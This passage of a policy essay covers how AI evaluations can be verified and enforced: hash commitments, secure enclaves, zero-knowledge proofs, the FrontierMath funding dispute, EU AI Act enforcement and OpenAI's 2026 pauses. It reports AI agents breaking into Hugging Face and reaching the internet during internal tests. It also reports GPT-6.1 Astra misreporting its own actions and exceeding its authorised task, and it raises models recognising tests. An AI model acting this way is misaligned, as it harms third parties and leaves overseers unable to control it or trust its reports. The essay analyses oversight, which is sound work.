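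American officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review both papers. The board could not block publication or order changes, as *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* explains. In December 2011 it unanimously recommended that the journals leave out the information needed to replicate the experiments, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. Authorised researchers were to receive the full details.

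The board thought the potential harm of full publication outweighed the benefits, but people disagreed about how large the harm was. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* cites Fouchier's figure of 340 deaths among 577 confirmed human cases. The virologist Peter Palese objected that this figure made the virus look too deadly, because doctors were counting only severe cases.

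The board's plan lasted about three months. At the end of a February 2012 meeting at the World Health Organization in Geneva, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries wrote a letter asking the journals to publish everything. The board then reviewed revised manuscripts with more information about how easily the viruses spread, decided the research was less dangerous than it had first seemed, and recommended full publication. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's the following month.

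In *One Study, Two Paths*, board member Ken Berns gave a more practical reason for the reversal. He said that the officials "couldn't make redaction work" because there was no good international way to send the details to people who needed them and no agency would take on the job.

Redaction therefore requires an institution that can decide who sees the full version. Governments now have AI testing institutes that could do this for dangerous test results, at least within their own countries. The flu board had to improvise after the scientists had finished their papers and Fouchier had described his results at a conference. A developer and its examiners could avoid this by agreeing before a test who will receive the complete results.

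### Held-back questions

Evaluators can protect a test by publishing a few of its questions, so that everyone can see what the test is like, and keeping the rest private to score models. If a model does much better on the public questions than on equally hard private ones, it has probably seen the public ones before. This method can show that a score did not come from memorised answers, but only if the private questions stayed private.

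An evaluator who tests a closed model through the company's usual interface sends the company every question. Many companies promise not to keep the questions, but the evaluator cannot verify this. The safest questions are those that no model has processed before, and each question meets that condition only the first time it is used.

FrontierMath, a set of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems, shows what can go wrong. The research institute Epoch AI announced it in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI said its new o3 model had solved 25.2% of the problems, up from a previous best of 2.0%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. That same day, Epoch AI first acknowledged OpenAI's support in its paper.

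In January 2025 a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that many of the more than 60 mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known that OpenAI was paying. The contributors had signed agreements to keep the problems secret, and most had apparently believed that only Epoch AI would use them.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see all the problems and solutions, except the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finishing. Epoch AI needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, and OpenAI gave it only shortly before the o3 announcement. The contract allowed Epoch AI to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, but Epoch AI did not do this consistently.

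Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI apologised in the comments on LessWrong and said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems. Commenters pointed out that a company could still run the benchmark on many experimental versions of a model and keep whichever changes raised the score. OpenAI staff denied that the problems had guided the development of o3.

None of this shows that OpenAI cheated. The Decoder reported that Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed the result but said that "Epoch can't vouch for it until we independently evaluate the model". When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI tested it and got a score of about 10%. That test did not settle whether the first score was fair, because the model, the set of problems and probably the amount of computing power differed from those used in December.

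The 50 problems with hidden solutions were a sensible but small remedy. A score of 25% on 50 problems has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way, so the set could reveal only a large inflation of the score. It would have been easier and more useful to disclose that the company with the most to gain from a high score could see most of the test, which the public had heard was secret.

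Secrecy also hid mistakes in the test. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The June correction addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Sceptical engineers could look for faults in SWE-bench because its questions were public. Epoch AI has published only twelve FrontierMath problems, so outsiders had to wait about 18 months for the institute to find the errors in the others.

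### A fingerprint for a file

A company that cannot publish a file can still prove later that it has not altered the file, by first publishing a hash, a short string of characters calculated from the file's contents. SHA-256, a common method, turns any file into 64 characters. Changing "hello" to "Hello" changes the start of the hash from 2cf24dba to 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to create two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, or to reconstruct a long, unpredictable file from its hash.

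Suppose a developer tries 1,000 times to make its new model help with a cyberattack, and the model helps 12 times.

1. Before the release, the developer puts all 1,000 transcripts into one file and calculates the file's hash.
2. It prints the hash in the system card, next to its claim of a 1.2% success rate.
3. Six months later, an auditor receives the file under a confidentiality agreement and calculates the hash again.
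4. If the two hashes match, the auditor reads the transcripts and counts the successes.

A developer can keep a file secret but publish its hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. This is called a **hash commitment**. If the file later produces the same hash, that proves the developer has not changed it since publishing the hash. This is useful if a serious incident has since given the developer a reason to alter the file. Anyone can see the hash and its publication date, but only someone with the file can test whether it matches.

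The match does not prove that the file was complete or accurate. Suppose the developer made 1,400 attempts and left out 400, in which the model helped 60 times. The real success rate would be 72 in 1,400, or 5.1%, but the hash of the smaller file would still match. Similarly, in the Hugging Face investigation, METR could have used a hash to confirm that the first transcripts OpenAI supplied were unaltered, but not to find out that most of the others were missing.

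The hash also doesn't show that the test was any good. The attack may have been too easy or the grading wrong, and the developer may have tested a different version of the model from the one it released. An auditor has to check for these problems separately.

Developers can close some of these gaps by publishing the number of attempts and the scoring rules before testing starts, then logging a hash after each attempt. A missing run will then be visible in the log. The auditor can also compare the log with records of how much computing the tests used. A company could still run a trial secretly on other machines, but it would have to hide its use of those machines too.

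Hashes can also reduce how much the auditor needs to see. The developer can hash each transcript separately, combine the hashes into one, and publish it. The auditor then picks 50 of the 1,000 transcripts at random and checks that they belong to the original set, while the rest stay in the company. If the developer scored 5% of the transcripts wrongly, the auditor has about a 93% chance of picking at least one of them.

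### Testing a model inside a sealed computer

A hash helps after the test, but it doesn't stop the developer from seeing the questions during it. A **secure enclave** can prevent that. It is a protected part of a computer chip that encrypts its memory, so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how an evaluator and a developer can use one together.

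The chip's manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip and publishes a certificate for it. When the enclave starts, the chip uses this key to sign a hash of the software it is running. The evaluator and the developer each compare this hash with the hash of the software they agreed to. If the hashes match, the evaluator uploads the encrypted questions and the developer uploads the encrypted model. After both approve the code, the enclave runs the test and sends the results only to the people they chose. Then it shuts down and the temporary memory key disappears.

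The two sides still have to trust the manufacturer, which could mishandle its keys or help the company that runs the computer get round the protection. Researchers have also found ways to attack several kinds of enclave. The signed hash only helps if somebody has read the software and confirmed that it doesn't secretly copy the questions or the model.

Early trials used harmless material. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 trial in which Anthropic, the UK institute and the nonprofit OpenMined tested an old public model, GPT-2, on five questions from a public biology dataset. The exercise took 28 minutes. The computers needed 71 seconds, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run and approving it.

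In August 2026 Google announced the first double-blind test of a company's own closed model with another organisation's private questions. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) explain in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that previously either evaluators had to show Google their questions or Google had to hand over its model. Neither was necessary in this test. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), where Miles Brundage works, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on previously unused questions about weapons, cyberattacks and other harms. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own questions.

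The pilot protected real secrets on both sides, which makes it much better evidence than the 2024 trial. But Google could not remove all of its private code from the software in time, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not inspect everything that ran alongside its questions. Google also owned the model, supplied the cloud computers and ran the service that verified the enclave's signature, so an evaluator who distrusted Google would have been only partly reassured. The paper on the pilot gives no test scores, so the public learned that the method can work but did not learn how safe Gemini is.

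Gemini Flash Lite is also a small model that fits on one graphics chip (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI. The largest models need many chips working together, and the pilot did not test whether enclaves can protect many chips at once. The overhead depends heavily on the hardware. Trask and colleagues put the extra computing at less than 5% for the GPU they used. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues used an enclave without a GPU and paid $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on an ordinary GPU. They had to compress an already small model to fit it in the enclave, and its accuracy on a general knowledge test was 51.4%, compared with 58.9% before compression.

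Their design makes more of the result public, however. The enclave publishes a signed statement that links the score to hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. When a customer later uses the model in an enclave, the customer's software can check that its hash matches the model that took the test. This check would catch a company that had one model audited and then sold a cheaper one. It wouldn't help if the questions were poor or the model behaved well only because it recognised the test.

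Enclaves may eventually also give auditors deeper access. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells the technology, has described a project with the Brussels think tank Pour Demain in which an auditor could record and alter some of a model's internal activity without taking a copy of the weights.

### Proof without trusting the chip

A **zero-knowledge proof** lets someone show that a calculation is correct without revealing the private numbers in it. It depends on mathematics, so nobody has to trust a chip's manufacturer. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to AI tests.

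The developer first publishes a hash of the model's weights, which we can call *h*. It then converts the model into a long list of simple arithmetic steps and runs the test. For a question *x* and an answer *y*, the proof shows that the developer has weights *W* for which

hash(*W*) = *h* and model(*W*, *x*) = *y*

Anyone can check the proof without seeing *W*. The developer can combine the proofs for all the questions into one proof of the total score. A customer who later suspects that the company has switched models can demand a proof for a particular answer.

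This method comes closest to what the critics want, because the whole public can repeat the check. But the proof shows only that a certain model gave certain answers. The developer may have picked easy questions, or proved the results of one test and kept quiet about another. The method also doesn't hide the questions from the developer, as *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) acknowledges about a recent version. An evaluator with a secret test would therefore still want an enclave.

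These proofs are also slow to produce. South and colleagues used only small models. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (November 2026) reported that a proof for about 1,000 tokens from a model with 7 billion parameters took 34 seconds, or 341 times as long as running the model normally. At that rate, 1,000 answers of that length would take less than two minutes to generate but more than nine hours to prove. Leading models are far larger, and a single agent's transcript can run to millions of tokens.

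Cryptographic proofs are becoming faster to produce. *Sable* (2026) describes a system that needs 40 to 64 times less proving time than an earlier one for the same amount of work. But part of the gain comes from a faster chip, and the system does not yet hide the weights. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) presents a method that needs less computation because it reveals and checks only part of each calculation, but its guarantee is weaker.

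Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that most of these systems have another problem. They prove the behaviour of a simplified copy of the model, which rounds numbers differently from the real one. His alternative checks random samples of what the real model did. With its default settings, a company could skip almost half of certain calculations and still pass. Song chose these settings to catch a company that swaps in a cheaper model, and stricter ones need more computation. He is an independent researcher and the work is a preprint, so other specialists still need to test it.

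### Planting false claims on purpose

All of these tools work on files and calculations, so they can't establish when a manager first heard about an incident or why nobody stopped a test. Somebody has to interview people to find that out, and readers have to rely on the interviewer. For claims about a model's score, though, researchers could measure how much harder secrecy makes them to check.

An independent body could take an older model that its developer is now willing to share and write 20 claims about it. Half would be true, and the rest would contain the faults that worry critics, such as a missing batch of bad results, a broken grader or a switched model. One team of auditors would have full access, while another could use only enclaves, hashes and redacted documents. A third group would see only what the restricted team was allowed to publish.

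If the restricted auditors caught nearly as many false claims as the team with full access, companies could no longer plausibly argue that confidentiality rules out a serious check. The third group's results would test the critics' argument that the audit moves the public's trust from the company to the auditor. The critics would be right if the group's members could only repeat the auditors' verdicts, but if they could also tell which claims were false, the public would not need the secrets to judge the claims.

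## Does an unfavourable finding change what companies do?

An auditor can catch a false claim without changing what the company does. Some people expect exposure to be enough, because a developer that looks careless can lose customers, staff and government goodwill. Others answer that a company can read a harsh report and carry on as before. They see checking as only consultation unless it comes with the power to make a company stop or fix something.

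Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on involving residents in plans to rebuild their neighbourhoods, drew this distinction in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969). She sorted the ways officials involved residents into eight rungs. On the bottom two, manipulation and therapy, officials try to win residents over or treat their complaints as an illness to cure. On the next three, informing, consultation and placation, residents hear about the plan, comment on it or get a few seats on a committee, but officials can still ignore them. Residents can bargain over the plan or decide it themselves only on the top three, which are partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

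*Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) places most attempts to involve the public in AI on the informing and consulting rungs of Arnstein's ladder of participation. The citizen panels on AI mostly belong there too. Professional evaluators know far more than the residents Arnstein wrote about, but they are only slightly higher on it. Transluce can take a dispute with OpenAI to a board committee, but the committee can hear the dispute and do nothing.

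A public rule can also be one that people have no right to enforce. Gaikwad and colleagues found that North Carolina tells its agencies to notify people whom their AI systems may affect, but the same document states that it creates no enforceable right, so someone who never gets a notice can't use it to demand one.

### Promises without penalties

Voluntary promises are a good test of whether concern for reputation influences companies, because little else holds them to such promises. In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight commitments on matters such as testing, security and public reporting, and Apple joined in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked how far the companies had kept their word in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched each company's own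 publications up to the end of 2024. A company scored a point for each question where its documents showed that it had done what it promised.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%. The companies did worst on protecting their models' weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A zero means only that the researchers found no public proof. The companies had promised to publish reports under just one of the eight commitments, and they have good reason not to describe their security in detail. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The scores also don't show whether the promises changed the companies' behaviour. The six highest scorers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum and may have been doing most of these things anyway. Wang and colleagues fault the White House for creating no way to monitor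 the commitments. They suggest that companies report after six months on what they did to meet each one.

Making a duty official does not guarantee public proof that it was carried out, either. Gaikwad and colleagues cite a review of 45 federal requirements on AI, which could confirm from public records that agencies had carried out fewer than 40% of them.

A company can also withdraw a promise. Anthropic had pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it removed the unconditional pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A serious argument for this change is that a company that pauses alone may let a less careful one take the lead. But Anthropic made the decision itself, and no outside body could object, demand reasons or impose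 consequences. Rost notes that the same was true when Anthropic revised the policy in May 2025.

The accord that six technology companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 has the same weakness, because nobody can enforce it in court. The accord may have had some effect, since OpenAI has linked its November agreements with evaluators to it. But Altman had promised evaluators access more than two weeks before the signing.

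### What the European Commission can do

The European Commission has powers that the British and American testing institutes lack. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to run its own evaluations of general-purpose models, demand technical documents from their providers, order corrective steps and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

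The AI Office first used these powers in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of formal requests for information. One set went to developers of some of the most advanced models and concerned safety, security and outside evaluation. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training content. Companies must answer, and they risk a fine if their answers are false, incomplete or misleading. If the answers are not good enough, the office can test the model.

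In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many times their models had broken into other organisations' systems, whether these incidents had affected European companies, and what the two developers had changed since. It received their replies on 24 November. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations in December but might wait until January. The Commission had not fined either company. Officially, it said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies, as Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* reported.

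After four months, the Commission had mainly used its mildest power, which is to ask companies questions. This is still more power than METR had in August, because the Commission writes its own questions and can punish misleading answers. METR had to agree its seven questions with OpenAI beforehand. The public gains less, because the Commission has not published the replies.

The Commission may also face a legal obstacle. The AI Act exempts some research and development done before a product goes on sale, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal test. But the Act also requires providers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce risks during development, and Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could breach this requirement. If the exemption covers the incidents, the Commission will have little power over internal testing, where the most worrying behaviour has occurred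 so far.

Enforcement under another European law, the Digital Services Act, suggests how long this could take. The Commission opened an inquiry into the social network X in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million in December 2025, partly for failing to give researchers proper access to data, according to The Paypers' *European Commission probes X over Grok under Digital Services Act*. An AI developer may replace its leading model several times in two years.

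Regulators can also have a strong power and never use it. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of Credit Suisse, which collapsed over a weekend in 2023. Its Swiss supervisor had worried about the bank for years and had used many of its supervisory powers, but not the strongest.

### Why OpenAI stopped

OpenAI held back its own work four times between July and September 2026, though nobody outside the company had ordered it to. It explained the first two decisions in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

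| When | What OpenAI stopped | The reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| July | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use internet tools | The attack on Hugging Face |
| August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release, and its largest planned run for longer | The attack, and signs that Astra might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks |
| September | Training of its most capable models, for 11 days | A research model had used a configuration error to reach the internet |
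| 28 September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests of the model's honesty and obedience |

The August pause is the hardest to explain. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that OpenAI told journalists its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". She also notes that OpenAI had committed in its Preparedness Framework to pause development if a model reached the Critical level. Elsewhere OpenAI presented the pause as keeping a safety commitment after the Hugging Face incident. The incident and the Critical-level commitment may both have mattered, but an outsider can't tell whether either would have been enough alone. OpenAI decided on 7 August that Astra might be at the Critical level, but it did not say when the two-week pause began, so readers don't know which came first.

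METR's published report cannot have caused the pause, because it came out on 26 August, eight days after OpenAI announced the pause. OpenAI had brought in METR and Redwood by late July (OpenAI, 2026), so their researchers may have influenced the decision privately. OpenAI did not mention their findings in its announcement.

Publicity may have contributed to OpenAI's decision to pause training. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI's engineers noticed some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand how much it mattered until an audit in July. Hugging Face then reported the attack, and OpenAI named its own models as the attackers a few days later, according to Профиль's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*. OpenAI therefore learned how serious the problem was at about the same time as the public, so either its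 own discovery or the publicity could have led to the pause.

OpenAI also decided for itself when to resume training. During the September pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and reached the internet, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October, so anyone who thought it was premature could not object until three weeks after it happened.

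### A model that OpenAI kept back

OpenAI's decision to shelve the release of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that an unfavourable finding can stop a product. The company had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done, and that it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

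OpenAI's own staff made this finding, and outsiders know little about it. According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, Jain told the Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but the newspaper's report did not name them. Without knowing the tests, the scores and the pass mark, outsiders cannot tell whether the model failed badly or narrowly.

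Several states were investigating OpenAI at the time, and its chief executive had just endorsed a slower pace of development, so no one can say whether the company would have released the model otherwise. Withholding it may also have been a smaller sacrifice than it seems, because OpenAI had added two models to its range the week before and said more would follow soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. Jain also said the company has an extremely high bar for models it ships to users, which doesn't tell us how much its staff could still use this one.

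Outsiders' findings and public disclosures have changed what developers do in smaller ways. OpenAI says it repaired the weaknesses that METR and Redwood had found in its live safeguards. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test transcripts and found three break-ins, and later a fourth. This is good evidence that exposure can change what companies do, because one company's disclosure led a rival to look for the same fault in its own work. But a search or a repair is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than giving up a release.

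### Who has to prove what

OpenAI only had to convince itself that GPT-6.1 Astra was not good enough, but an outsider who wants a developer to stop usually has to convince someone else. The outcome then depends heavily on who bears the burden of proof. If critics must prove that a model is dangerous before anyone can restrict it, the developer benefits when evidence is missing, and it also controls most of the evidence.

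Other industries have taken advantage of a rule that evidence of harm must be conclusive before anyone acts. Tobacco companies pointed to inconclusive studies for decades to delay action on smoking, and an executive at one of them wrote in a 1969 memo that "doubt is our product". Fossil fuel companies misled the public about climate change although their own internal reports had predicted severe harm. Neither industry had to show that its product was safe, because it could delay action by asking for more certainty.

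A regulator who demanded proof that a model is harmless would have to refuse every model, because no test can prove that. Barnett and Thiergart would accept a halt until developers can justify their assumptions, while Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of justification on governments. Some demands for better evidence are reasonable and not delaying tactics, such as asking how much danger a model adds to what people can already do with a search engine.

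Some AI policy researchers want governments to make developers produce the missing evidence instead of waiting for it. Governments could reward testing before release, require companies to publish more about their safety practices, and track harm after release. They could also protect independent researchers. Someone who tries to break a model's safeguards to measure them usually violates the company's terms of service, and can lose access or face a lawsuit. In 2024, about 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour, a promise that companies will not punish such research when it is done in good faith.

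Another proposal is to agree on the response before the evidence arrives. Under such an if-then rule, a government might require a developer to suspend a model's release if an independent tester shows that the model can copy itself and avoid shutdown. The sceptics and the worried experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project could both support this rule, since they disagreed mainly about whether such evidence would ever appear.

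OpenAI's commitment to pause at the Critical level is also an if-then rule, but OpenAI set the threshold, judged whether Astra had reached it, and decided what counted as an adequate pause. Some work on Astra continued under stricter security, and OpenAI began releasing the model in September. That may have been the right decision, but no outsider had the authority to overrule it.

### Explaining a decision in public

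Sweden's Council on Legislation (Lagrådet), set up in 1909, can criticise the government's bills but cannot block them. Its members are senior judges, who examine important bills before parliament votes and publish an opinion on whether each is legally sound. In 2018 they sharply criticised a bill that would let some rejected asylum seekers stay in Sweden to finish school. The government went ahead with the bill, and parliament passed it.

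Company law has a similar arrangement called "comply or explain", in which a firm must follow a code of conduct or state publicly why it has not. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite Lagrådet as a precedent for a new body that would judge AI companies. Companies would first state publicly who inside the company can stop a dangerous project, who outside it checks that decision, and what happens when AI systems build new ones faster than anyone can check. A proper answer would name a person, give a date and a number that others can measure, and describe a power to stop the project, saying whether anyone has used or tested it.

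The body would have five to seven members, none of them from a company it judges. It would publish each answer, its own verdict and the company's response, all unedited. It could not inspect models or certify that they are safe. The plan would cost little, and one company could begin by answering the questions next week. Three of the four people who wrote the plan disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review. The four present their historical examples as illustrations, not as evidence that the idea would work for AI.

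The comparison with Sweden is weaker than it looks. The Swedish constitution sets out when the government should consult the judges, and members of parliament can vote against a bill that the judges have criticised. An AI company could ignore the new body, and its customers may never hear of the verdict. The body would be at consultation or just above it on Arnstein's ladder. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept this. They want contracts, and later laws, to give outside supervisors authority to stop a training run or a release.

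Rost points out that when a developer refuses to let the UK AI Security Institute test a model before release, nobody has to tell Parliament or the public. Requiring the institute to publish each refusal, along with the company's reasons, could close this gap quickly. Legislators could then at least ask about the refusal before the model came out.

### Recording what a company knew

Much of the uncertainty about OpenAI's motives is about when things happened. A developer could write a short record whenever it delays, restricts or approves a model. The record would state what the developer's tests had found, what outsiders had told it, and which journalists or officials had been asking questions. The developer could publish a hash of the record the same day, and an auditor could later compare the record with messages and test results from the time.

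With a few dozen such records from several companies, researchers could compare how developers respond to findings from their own staff, from evaluators who can only publish, and from regulators who can give orders. They would have to compare problems of similar seriousness and separate minor fixes from cancelled releases. If developers gave up valuable products about as often when an evaluator could only publish as when a regulator could force them to, that would suggest publicity works better than its critics think. Legislators would have a strong reason to give outside evaluators the power to stop a release if developers gave up such products only when a regulator could force them to.
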